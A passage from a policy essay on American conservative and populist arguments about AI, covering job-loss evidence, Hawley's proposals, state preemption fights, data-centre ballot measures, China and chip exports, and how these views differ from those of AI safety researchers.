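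According to Irwin and Brown, the researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Many had also overhired during the pandemic and were shrinking again. In April 2023, ChatGPT had been out for less than five months, which was not long enough to put many people out of work. Measuring a shortfall against an old trend does not show how much each of these causes contributed.

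Job advertisements are a better clue. The entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI use is widespread, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The drop is small, though, and technology companies, which use a lot of AI, were also among those that had hired too many people.

RAISE US has its own interests in the question. Gina Raimondo, a Democrat who was Biden's commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, founded it with more than $500 million to spend on training and other programmes. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Companies that sell AI probably want the public to see job losses as a problem that training can solve.

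*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The study adjusted for shocks to each firm, so a company that cut staff everywhere because borrowing had become expensive would not distort the result. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them, which is the distinction Hawley draws between replacement and augmentation.

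Even this study can't prove that AI was the cause, because firms might have hired too many junior programmers in particular during the pandemic. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told a Senate panel in July 2026 that some of the slowdown in hiring young workers may have begun before the major generative AI models came out, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). She also said early evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI.

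*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no detectable effect of AI on employment. But real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations where people used AI most, and the lowest earners lost the most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, had found that firms adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employed, not what they paid. Both could be right, because a fall in hiring among 22-year-olds may be too small to show up in the figures for a whole occupation. If Edlich and Slok are closer to the truth, many people will keep their calling but earn less from it, which would shift the concern from vocation toward the economist's question about income.

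A *Wall Street Journal* headline from September 2026, listed in the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*, said workers without degrees were having one of their best job markets in years. This is awkward for Hawley, whose speech was mostly about people who work with their hands.

It is too early to say that Amodei was wrong, because his forecast runs to 2030 and AI is improving quickly. A survey of finance chiefs, which Fortune reported in March 2026, projected that AI would eliminate about 502,000 jobs that year, or 0.4% of the total. Company statements are an unreliable guide to how many layoffs AI causes. Altman said in February that some firms were "AI-washing" layoffs, or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

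### Reserving jobs and counting losses

Hawley's boldest proposal is that "most jobs should be reserved for humans". His 2025 list of such work covered driving, making contracts, advising on critical medical treatment and acting as a legal agent. In First Things he added dispensing medication, giving personal counsel and arguing in court. He also wrote there that he supports any technology that helps commercial drivers but opposes replacing them.

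The reasons for reserving these jobs differ. A patient may want a doctor who can be barred from practice for a mistake, even if there are plenty of jobs for doctors. Truck driving is on the list mainly because millions of people make their living from it. Reserving that job for humans could lead to avoidable deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and Waymo's published data show that its driverless cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same city streets. Driverless heavy trucks may not be safer on highways, but a permanent ban would apply even if they were.

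Unions offer a way to protect drivers without a national list of human-only jobs. In June 2026, Hawley spoke to the Teamsters, whose members include many truck drivers. He backed a bill that had just passed the House to stop employers from dragging out talks over a new union's first contract, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). Drivers could then bargain over automation themselves. But only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and few of them are junior office staff.

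Hawley also wants companies to report the jobs they lose to AI. On 5 November 2025, he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or begun retraining because of AI. They would also report positions they had decided not to refill. The department would publish the results and could extend the requirement to large private companies.

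A change would count only if it was "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill doesn't define. Companies would decide this themselves, and the bill sets no penalty for getting it wrong. They could blame AI for ordinary cuts to impress investors, or blame the economy for cuts caused by AI to avoid a boycott.

The bill would also miss much of what Burning Glass and RAISE US describe. A bank would have to report an empty position if a clerk left and software took over the work, but it would have nothing to report if it grew without creating the 50 graduate jobs it once would have. The bill also doesn't ask for workers' ages or wages, though the Labor Department could demand more information. Still, quarterly figures from thousands of employers would be better than guesses by chief executives.

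The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* has made little progress. It has two Democratic co-sponsors and no Republican ones, according to AIP, and is still in committee, according to PolicySoup. A House version followed on 18 June 2026. More Republicans have signed on to a milder bill by Jim Banks of Indiana, which would add questions about AI to federal surveys and encourage companies to share data voluntarily. But it would also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, Roll Call reported.

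### A choice for the Republican Party

On 2 June 2026 Hawley made the argument to his own side in the main speech at a gala held by American Compass, a populist think tank with close ties to Vance and to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The Dispatch reported that about 500 people attended, including administration officials and senior members of Vance's staff. Hawley did not criticise Trump, but the reporter interpreted the speech as an implicit indictment of Vance's views on AI and his friendships with Silicon Valley investors.

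In a keynote speech, Sen. Josh Hawley said Republicans could be "the party of the boardroom" or "the party of the covenant", according to his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026). The covenant is the promise that Puritan settlers made in 1630 to live in liberty under God. In First Things, where he used much of the same material, he argues that Americans have repeatedly put people before money, for instance by limiting the working day to eight hours and ending child labour. He describes a K-shaped economy, in which investors and engineers rise while truckers, paralegals and new graduates fall. He says Republicans can't serve both donors and workers.

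Free-market Republicans can answer that the eight-hour day limited working hours but did not stop employers from buying machines. Those machines raised output, which is partly why workers could earn more in fewer hours. Hawley was milder a week later in The Free Press. He accepted that the economy is "not zero-sum" and that automation in one field may create openings in another. On jobs, he asked the government to find out what was happening and help people adapt, and he did not repeat the demand to reserve work for humans.

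Vance had answered the populists in March 2025, at a Washington conference organised by Andreessen Horowitz. He said that populists and technologists shared an enemy in cheap labour, which he called a "crutch" that holds back innovation. In his account, American companies moved factories to low-wage countries or brought in low-wage migrants, which gave them less reason to invent better ways of working, and the country lost its industry and became less inventive. He argued that tariffs and a closed border would force companies to buy machines that made American workers more productive, and that wages would rise. Vance recalled that people had expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, but that the tellers moved on to more useful tasks.

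The history is less comforting than Vance suggested. The number of bank tellers did hold up for decades, but it has fallen steeply since about 2010 as customers moved to banking apps. A closer test of his theory came in 1964, when the United States ended the Bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican farm workers. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found in 2018 that farmers turned to machines where they could, as Vance would predict, but that the wages of American farm workers did not measurably rise. AI may also prove to be the cheapest labour of all, and companies used to cheap labour from abroad could use AI instead.

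The White House bases its case on new jobs. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it promised that AI would complement Americans' work rather than replace it, and that building data centres and power plants would create well-paid jobs for people such as electricians. It also promised retraining. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, lends this some support. It estimates that the economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, with much of the growth in healthcare, construction and management.

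They also estimate that about 11 million people in declining occupations may have to find new kinds of work, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Most of the shrinking jobs are poorly paid, and roughly 85% of the growing ones require a credential. Hawley's complaint that "transitions are not free" is therefore compatible with the White House's forecast. Data centres also create few permanent jobs, because they need many builders for a few years but few staff afterwards.

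### Visas

The same people also disagree about immigration, though the sides are slightly different. The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign specialists, many of them programmers, and Congress limits most new visas to 85,000 a year. In December 2024 Trump's choice of Sriram Krishnan as an AI adviser set off a public fight, because Krishnan had favoured more skilled immigration. Musk defended the visas, Bannon called them a scam, and Trump sided with Musk. Nine months later Trump moved towards Bannon's position and imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad.

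Populists see both AI and H-1B visas as ways for tech companies to avoid paying Americans. They find it suspicious that these companies tell computer science graduates that software can do their work while asking the government for more foreign programmers. The tech right answers that the industry needs a small number of exceptional researchers to stay ahead of China, and that immigrants founded or lead many of the best AI companies. That is a good reason to admit exceptional people, but a weaker defence of the H-1B programme, which for years chose among most applicants by lottery.

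Restricting visas could also speed up the automation that populists fear. A company that can't bring in a programmer may hire an American, but it may also buy more AI or move the job abroad. Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, found that multinational companies responded to earlier H-1B limits by hiring more people in countries such as India, China and Canada. Vance can welcome the extra automation, since he wants scarce labour to push companies towards better machines. To prevent it, Hawley would have to restrict automation as well as visas, and a company could avoid both rules by moving the work abroad.

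## What do sovereignty and local control mean in these arguments?

Conservatives disagree about which level of government should have authority over AI. They use words like "sovereignty" and "self-government" for three separate claims: that states should write their own AI laws, that residents should decide whether anyone builds a data centre near them, and that the nation should control a technology its security depends on. A person can believe all three, but they often conflict. A county that bans data centres leaves the country with less computing power to compete with China, and a president who puts that competition first may try to override state laws.

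### The ten-year moratorium

A short provision that House Republicans added to Trump's budget bill in the spring of 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, voted for it without knowing about the provision. She later called the provision "a violation of state rights" and wrote that she would have voted no if she had known, Woolf reported.

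In the Senate, supporters turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, because a budget bill can escape a filibuster only if its provisions concern taxes or spending. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. They supported the rest of the bill and Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, but not a provision that took away "states’ powers to protect our citizens". Months later, Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that locking out for a decade everyone with the power and will to enforce rules was "genuinely scary".

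Cruz, the ban's main defender, tried to save it through a deal with Blackburn. They agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some state laws, including those on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, which matter to musicians in her state of Tennessee. But the exempt laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a company could have argued that almost any rule did. Bannon and others protested to Blackburn's office, and she withdrew her support. In the early hours of 1 July, she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, moved to strike the whole provision, and the Senate agreed by 99 to 1.

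Opposition to the ban was less solid than the vote suggests. Even Cruz voted to strike it once he knew he had lost. The real resistance among Republicans came from a smaller group, including Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, but the party's majority was so small that a few defections could defeat the provision.

Republicans had not become consistent defenders of the states, either. On the day the House passed the moratorium, Senate Republicans voted to revoke California's permission to set its own car-emission rules. Joe Allen of *War Room* openly wants to use the states to slow AI down. He told Mitchell that they should "impede these companies’ advancement" as much as possible and "throw sand in the gears" of harmful AI. Someone with that aim would presumably be just as happy if Washington did it.

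Supporters of preemption tried again that November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating the language again, and the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* found that voters opposed it. In early December, Republican leaders left it out of the bill.

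### Trump's order

Trump then acted without Congress by signing an executive order on 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Besides setting up the task force that would sue states, he told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose access to the money left over from a $42 billion programme to extend broadband, as far as federal law allowed. He also told other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

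Trump also asked for a draft federal law, and said it should not override state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the draft law, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, although the White House has said it will leave such laws alone.

A president has little power to override state laws by himself. The Constitution, treaties, and laws passed by Congress override conflicting state laws, as do rules that agencies make under authority from Congress. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that Trump "does not have the authority to ‘eliminate’ state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). DeSantis made the same objection from the right, saying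 that Congress could in theory override the states but an executive order could not.

Trump's lawyers can argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch, whom Trump appointed, wrote the main opinion.

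### Florida and Utah

DeSantis had announced his own plan a week before Trump signed the order. It included parental controls on chatbots, a ban on AI posing as a licensed therapist, and limits on insurers' use of AI to deny claims. It would also have stopped utilities from charging residents for the power, gas and water that large data centres use, and let local governments reject them. He had earlier called the campaign to strip states of their authority over AI a "subsidy to Big Tech".

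He disagreed partly with Republicans in his own state. The Florida Senate passed a version of the plan in the 2026 regular session, but leaders of the state House preferred to leave AI to the federal government, and the House did not take it up.

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, proposed a much tougher measure that September. According to *Florida Government Weekly Roundup* (2026), any company that owned, controlled or distributed an AI product involved in a crime would be liable. The company could be fined and made to compensate victims, and a court could suspend its business in Florida. Uthmeier was already investigating OpenAI because a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. He was also running for election. His proposal seems to cover companies that could not have foreseen the crime. Unless someone calls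 a special session, lawmakers will not consider it before March 2027, by which time DeSantis will have left office.

Utah's dispute began with a milder bill, HB 286, from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google. It would have required frontier AI companies to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and harm to children, and to report safety incidents to the state. It would also have penalized companies that broke the rules and given whistleblowers legal protection. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that Adam Raine's death had inspired Fiefia. A House committee approved the bill unanimously.

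On 12 February 2026 the White House sent Utah a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House, 2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration’s AI Agenda". The memo didn't specify which part was wrong. The bill's Senate sponsor said the White House had raised national security concerns without explaining them. The bill had already been stuck in the House since the start of the month, and Fiefia said he had heard objections from the administration before the memo arrived. The bill never got a floor vote.

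Governor Spencer Cox thought the White House was interfering in Utah's business. He was willing to leave companies alone while they developed models to compete with China, but he told a conference in Washington that he would get involved once they were "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". The distinction between building a model and selling it is sensible, though it would not justify all of Fiefia's bill, which also covered catastrophic risks from the models themselves. Utah legislators kept working on a separate bill about companion chatbots, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026).

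Other conservatives took Utah's side. The law firm Mintz (2026) reported that Republican legislators had signed a joint letter objecting to federal pressure on states to abandon such bills. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) pointed out that Fiefia's bill would create no new agency, give trial lawyers no new right to sue and leave technical design to the companies. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania who has her own chatbot bill, told NPR that she was only "mildly interested" in what Washington was doing, because it took too long.

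### Blackburn's bargain

Blackburn had helped to kill the moratorium, but she was also writing a law that would override some state rules. On 19 December 2025 she published an outline of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She rejected "AI amnesty" and asked for "one federal rulebook" to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). At a hearing in March 2026, she said Trump had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this" (Roll Call, 2026).

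Her position is consistent if she objected in July to removing state laws without replacing them. Her 291-page draft from March 2026 contains many federal rules that could replace them. It would impose a duty of care on AI developers and end Section 230, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). It also includes her Kids Online Safety Act and a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) called it the most comprehensive AI bill yet proposed in Congress.

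On 20 March the White House published its own four-page framework, which asked Congress for broad preemption and light rules enforced by existing agencies. Proskauer, another law firm, reported that the administration wanted a law by year's end. Blackburn welcomed the framework, but her duty of care would make companies responsible for much more than the White House proposed. Tim Estes of AngelQ told Mitchell that all of Trump's coalition except its technology donors could support her bill. The donors are a large exception, and Blackburn said technology companies pushed back "every single day". The Daily Signal noted that Cruz chairs the committee that would handle the bill, so she needs his cooperation.

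House Democrats introduced a bill to guarantee that states could keep regulating AI, according to Biometric Update. Both parties now make the states' rights argument in this dispute, and each may drop it if it can pass a national law it likes.

### The case for one national rule

An AI company usually offers the same model everywhere. If California requires one kind of safety test and Texas another, the company must satisfy both or build separate versions. Like other compliance costs, this burden falls hardest on small companies. Trump put this argument first in his order. Kratsios, his science adviser, told NPR that only Congress could give innovators certainty about how they may develop their products.

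Federal preemption can also protect a state's self-government from other states. A company that can't afford several versions of its model will follow the strictest rules in any large market, so California legislators may decide what people in Missouri can use. Missourians can't vote those legislators out, but they do elect members of Congress. Conservatives who dislike Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination have another reason to worry, because a model altered to satisfy Colorado may give the same altered answers in Alabama.

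Federal agencies are also better placed to judge national security risks, because they have classified information about Chinese hackers and biological weapons and can test a frontier model for dangers that a state office would struggle to recognise. The framers gave Congress power over interstate commerce partly because the states had been obstructing each other's trade, so respect for the Constitution gives conservatives no reason to think that every state law should survive.

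Most of the Republican critics accept much of this. Angela Paxton of Texas told NPR that avoiding a patchwork was "a good rule of thumb" and that she liked the idea of strong federal legislation. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI also preferred a federal standard to fifty state ones, but objected that the White House's proposal "does not earn the right to replace the good work states are doing". The disagreement is mostly about what the national rule would contain and whether states should have to stop regulating before Congress writes it.

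The moratorium was weak on both points because it would have removed state laws for a decade without replacing them. The argument about small companies also depends on the law. Differing state rules on age checks or hiring software could burden a small company. Fiefia's bill probably would not, because its safety plan requirement applied only to large developers, meaning OpenAI and its largest competitors.

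### Preemption by December 2026

States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them from Republicans, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026). In Illinois, Republicans and Democrats almost unanimously supported a law that requires large developers to hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own safety policies. The governor signed it in July.

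Trump's campaign had more effect in Colorado. On 14 May, the state replaced its 2024 law with one based mainly on notifying people. No court had yet ruled on the lawsuits from Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably helped, but Colorado's governor had been asking for changes since he signed the original law, and the legislature had already delayed it.

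On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on another theory for preempting state AI laws. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and on this theory a state law that made a model give less truthful answers would require deception. The commission proposed to treat a law like Colorado's as preempted wherever it conflicted with federal rules. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to do this. Even if the theory succeeded in court, it would not clearly apply to a law that only required companies to publish safety plans.

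The most promising bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described their first version in June, and members of both parties criticized it. The later text, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new requirements for AI developers to publish information about risks, undergo outside audits, or report incidents. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws such as those against fraud.

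On 19 November Trahan proposed a change that Broadband Breakfast calls "floor preemption". Federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. Illinois could keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones. But companies would still face different rules in different states, so the change would give up much of what Cruz and the White House wanted. Judges might also have to decide whether a state law that demands more audits but less disclosure is "more protective".

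Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little agreement in September, with Trump still opposed to regulation. Broadband Breakfast reported that none of the main attempts at preemption had become a statute by the end of November. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which makes a bill like the original moratorium very unlikely and one like Trahan's more likely, though Trump could still veto it.

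### Land, water and power bills

People who object to data centres are often defending a particular place. A large data centre can cover hundreds of acres, which may have been farmland, and its cooling fans and back-up generators make noise. Many also use water for cooling. Few jobs remain after construction ends, and the company that profits is usually based somewhere else. Conservatives who distrust Big Tech and value small towns can easily combine these complaints.

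Data centres can also affect the power bills of people who live much further away. One large data centre can use as much electricity as a city. A utility may need new lines and power stations to connect it, and regulators usually let the utility recover those costs from all its customers over decades. If the data centre's owner leaves early, households may have to pay for equipment that nobody needs. In July 2024 the price of keeping power stations available rose about ninefold at an auction held by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Ohio. PJM's independent monitor attributed more than half of the auction's total cost to existing and expected data centres.

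More demand for electricity doesn't always raise bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024 electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more, because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. A data centre is most likely to raise its neighbours' bills where the grid has little spare capacity and nobody makes the owner pay for the new equipment.

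The complaint about water is stronger locally than nationally. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, far less than the country's farmers use for irrigation in a day. But a data centre can still strain the water supply of a dry town that draws on the same wells. Some places have also benefited from the industry. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax from them.

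Trump has accepted the complaint about electricity bills. In his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026, he said technology companies "have the obligation to provide for their own power needs" (Mintz, 2026). The White House announced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge the next month. A company could still provide its own power and build where residents object.

Local opposition was already expensive by then. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) cites a Data Center Watch count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025. The total combines delays and cancellations, though, and a delay of a few months is much less serious for a company than a cancellation.

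### The November ballot measures

Voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November 2026, according to Bonatesta (2026). They approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that supported them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a plan to require a review of certain developments.

| What voters decided | Number |
|---|---|
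| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans, such as bans on large data centres | 12 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums, all in Maine | 3 |
| Approved other limits or statements of opposition | 7 |
| Defeated non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Defeated rezoning, land-use and negotiating measures that would have helped developers | 6 |

Some limits leave room for negotiation. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or needs over 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, another Ohio community, will require financial guarantees from developers of very large data centres who want certain tax breaks, which addresses the fear that a company will take the tax breaks and leave.

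The results are striking, but the places that voted were not a representative sample of the country. Measures usually reach a ballot where people are already angry, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. Nine of the 41 were non-binding. The votes also can't show how many people were worried about AI itself. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure among the concerns. Brookings describes data centres as a stand-in for wider anxiety about AI and jobs. That is plausible, but a person who wants cheap electricity and a quiet road would vote the same way.

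The movement against data centres isn't exclusively conservative. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) connects the results to a years-long campaign by Black environmental organisers over pollution and utility costs. The measures also conflict with the right's support for property rights, since a farmer whose neighbours vote for a ban may lose the best offer he will ever get for his land. Rejecting a data centre also gives a town little control over AI, because the company can build in the next county and the town's children can still use the same chatbots.

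Under Trump's order, states could keep their laws on data centres, apart from general reforms to permits. But a state can override its towns, much as Congress can override a state, and a governor who objects to orders from Washington may still want a data centre that a town has refused. More local votes were due in December 2026, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one on a ban in Mandan, North Dakota.

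### Would rules let China win?

Trump's order describes AI as a race with adversaries "for supremacy", and there is a serious argument for putting that race ahead of state and local wishes. The country with the best AI may have better cyberweapons, faster intelligence analysis and a more productive economy. Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, so even short delays could matter. If AI helps researchers build better AI, a small lead could grow quickly. A state that slows American developers would then be making a security decision with consequences for the whole country.

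The strength of this argument depends on the rule. An age check on companion chatbots does not reduce the number of chips available to a laboratory building a frontier model. Requiring a company to get a licence before training such a model could delay it for months. Widespread bans on data centres could do even more harm, because developers need huge amounts of computing power, and China can build power stations quickly without holding a local vote. People who cite competition with China as a reason to oppose state laws seldom make these distinctions.

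China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, companies there have had to follow rules on generative AI services for the public, including a requirement that the output uphold "core socialist values". Chinese developers have nearly caught up despite this, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that any regulation means losing the race. The example doesn't show that rules are harmless, because the Chinese government can relax its own whenever it likes and gives the industry a great deal of help.

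### Chips, and the refusal to copy China

Populists answer that the government should slow China's AI development before it tells Americans to give up their protections. The most advanced AI depends on chips designed by the American company Nvidia, and China cannot yet make chips as good. The United States began restricting their export in 2022. In December 2025, three days before he signed the order against state laws, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take a quarter of the revenue.

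Hawley told Mitchell that to beat China "we need to constrain their ability to leverage our own technology". Bannon accused the "Broligarchs" of trying to persuade officials that America could safely give the Chinese Communist Party its whole AI "ecosystem". Toscano told NPR that Sacks had worried a lot about China when Utah wanted safety plans, but had pushed harder than anyone to loosen the controls on chips, KUER reported. "So they want it both ways", Toscano said.

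Sacks replies that if Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they will buy from Huawei, which will use the revenue to improve its own. He thinks selling them slightly older chips keeps them dependent on American technology and pays for Nvidia's research. He could be right in the long run, but the sales help Chinese laboratories now, and people who think the next few years will decide the race should find that hard to accept. Export controls also have drawbacks, because smugglers get around them and the controls give China a stronger reason to develop its own chips.

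Some conservatives doubt that the United States should do whatever it takes to beat China in AI. Moore and Rodriguez, the evangelical ministers, did not want to win "at any cost", and the America First Policy Institute condemns Chinese-style mass surveillance. If the United States won by letting a few powerful companies watch everyone and ignore voters, it would become more like China. Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the institute, told Mitchell that the country needs to avoid both "unaccountable reign by big tech elites" and so much regulation that it loses. He did not say where the balance lies, and both dangers are hard to measure.

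### Talking to Beijing

In October 2025 Bannon and Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement doesn't mention China, but an American ban would achieve little if Chinese laboratories kept developing superintelligence. Conservatives who want a ban therefore need a binding agreement with Beijing, or some way to force China to stop.

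Conservatives have a precedent for an international agreement on AI. In 1987 Ronald Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles, and he insisted on inspections because he did not trust the other side. Large data centres are difficult to hide, and inspectors could count chips. But they would find it much harder to tell what the chips were doing, and a country that cheated might gain a decisive advantage before anyone noticed.

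Trump has begun talking to China without going nearly that far. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

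The promise is unwritten, so it binds neither government, and neither has explained how it would check the other's compliance. The talks still weaken the argument against regulation that every American limit on AI helps China. Trump can't consistently make that argument if he thinks China can accept limits too.

Nationalists prefer a deal between two presidents to anything involving the United Nations. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Populists generally share this distrust, because voters can't remove the officials who run international bodies, and China has a seat on most of those bodies. Pope Leo's request for international institutions with real power over AI is therefore unlikely to persuade Bannon or Hawley, though they share many of his fears.

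A formal treaty would be hard to reconcile with states' rights too. It would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and once in force it would override any conflicting state law. The Supreme Court settled this in 1920 in *Missouri v. Holland*, when it rejected the claim by Hawley's home state that a treaty with Britain to protect migratory birds had invaded the state's authority.

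## How do these arguments differ from those of AI safety researchers?

AI safety researchers were discussing international limits on AI years before Bannon signed a statement against superintelligence, and most of their reasons differ from his. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains their best-known declaration, a single sentence from May 2023 calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed.

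The sentence includes no explanation of how AI might cause extinction and no policy proposal, which made it easier to sign. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, added that people should also deal with the harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and malicious use. He wanted countries to cooperate on AI as they had to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

The researchers' case and the conservative one differ on six points, although people within each camp also disagree with one another.

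| | AI safety researchers | Conservative and populist critics |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Human extinction or permanent loss of control | Damage to children, families, jobs, faith and self-government |
| Who suffers | Everyone alive, and the generations who would have followed | Particular Americans, such as a teenager, a trucker or a town beside a data centre |
| Who is to blame | A race between companies and countries, and an unsolved technical problem | Technology companies, their owners and the officials who protect them |
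| Whose word counts as evidence | Scientists and people who build AI | Parents, workers, pastors and voters |
| Remedy | Safety research, testing and international limits | Lawsuits, age checks, protected jobs, state laws and local bans |
| Moral vocabulary | Risk, probability, priorities | Dignity, liberty, betrayal, sin |

The two groups clash most over blame. The Center for AI Safety put Altman and Amodei at the top of its list of notable signers, while Bannon counts them among the horsemen of the apocalypse. Many researchers can explain the danger without blaming individuals. A company that slows down loses customers and staff to a less careful rival, so even a frightened executive keeps going. Populists find this explanation too kind to executives who are also getting very rich, though both accounts may be true of the same person.

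The 2023 statement is persuasive because of who signed it. Hawley thinks a country governed by experts is not a republic, so he can't base his argument on expert authority. He doesn't need to, because a mother who has read her son's chat logs knows things that no computer scientist does. But her testimony can't establish what a machine that nobody has built yet would do, and researchers are better witnesses on that question.

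On the question of who suffers, the right is suspicious of longtermism, which Fortune (2025) describes as the idea that preventing existential risks should come before short-term causes. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Extinction would kill children alive today, so people can fear it without caring about the distant future, though longtermism is easily made to sound like neglecting those children for the sake of imaginary descendants. The researchers also disagree about remedies. Some groups concerned with existential risk want to pause AI development, while others fund technical research at the companies developing it. David Sacks nevertheless describes these groups as one machine.

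### A capable system with the wrong goal

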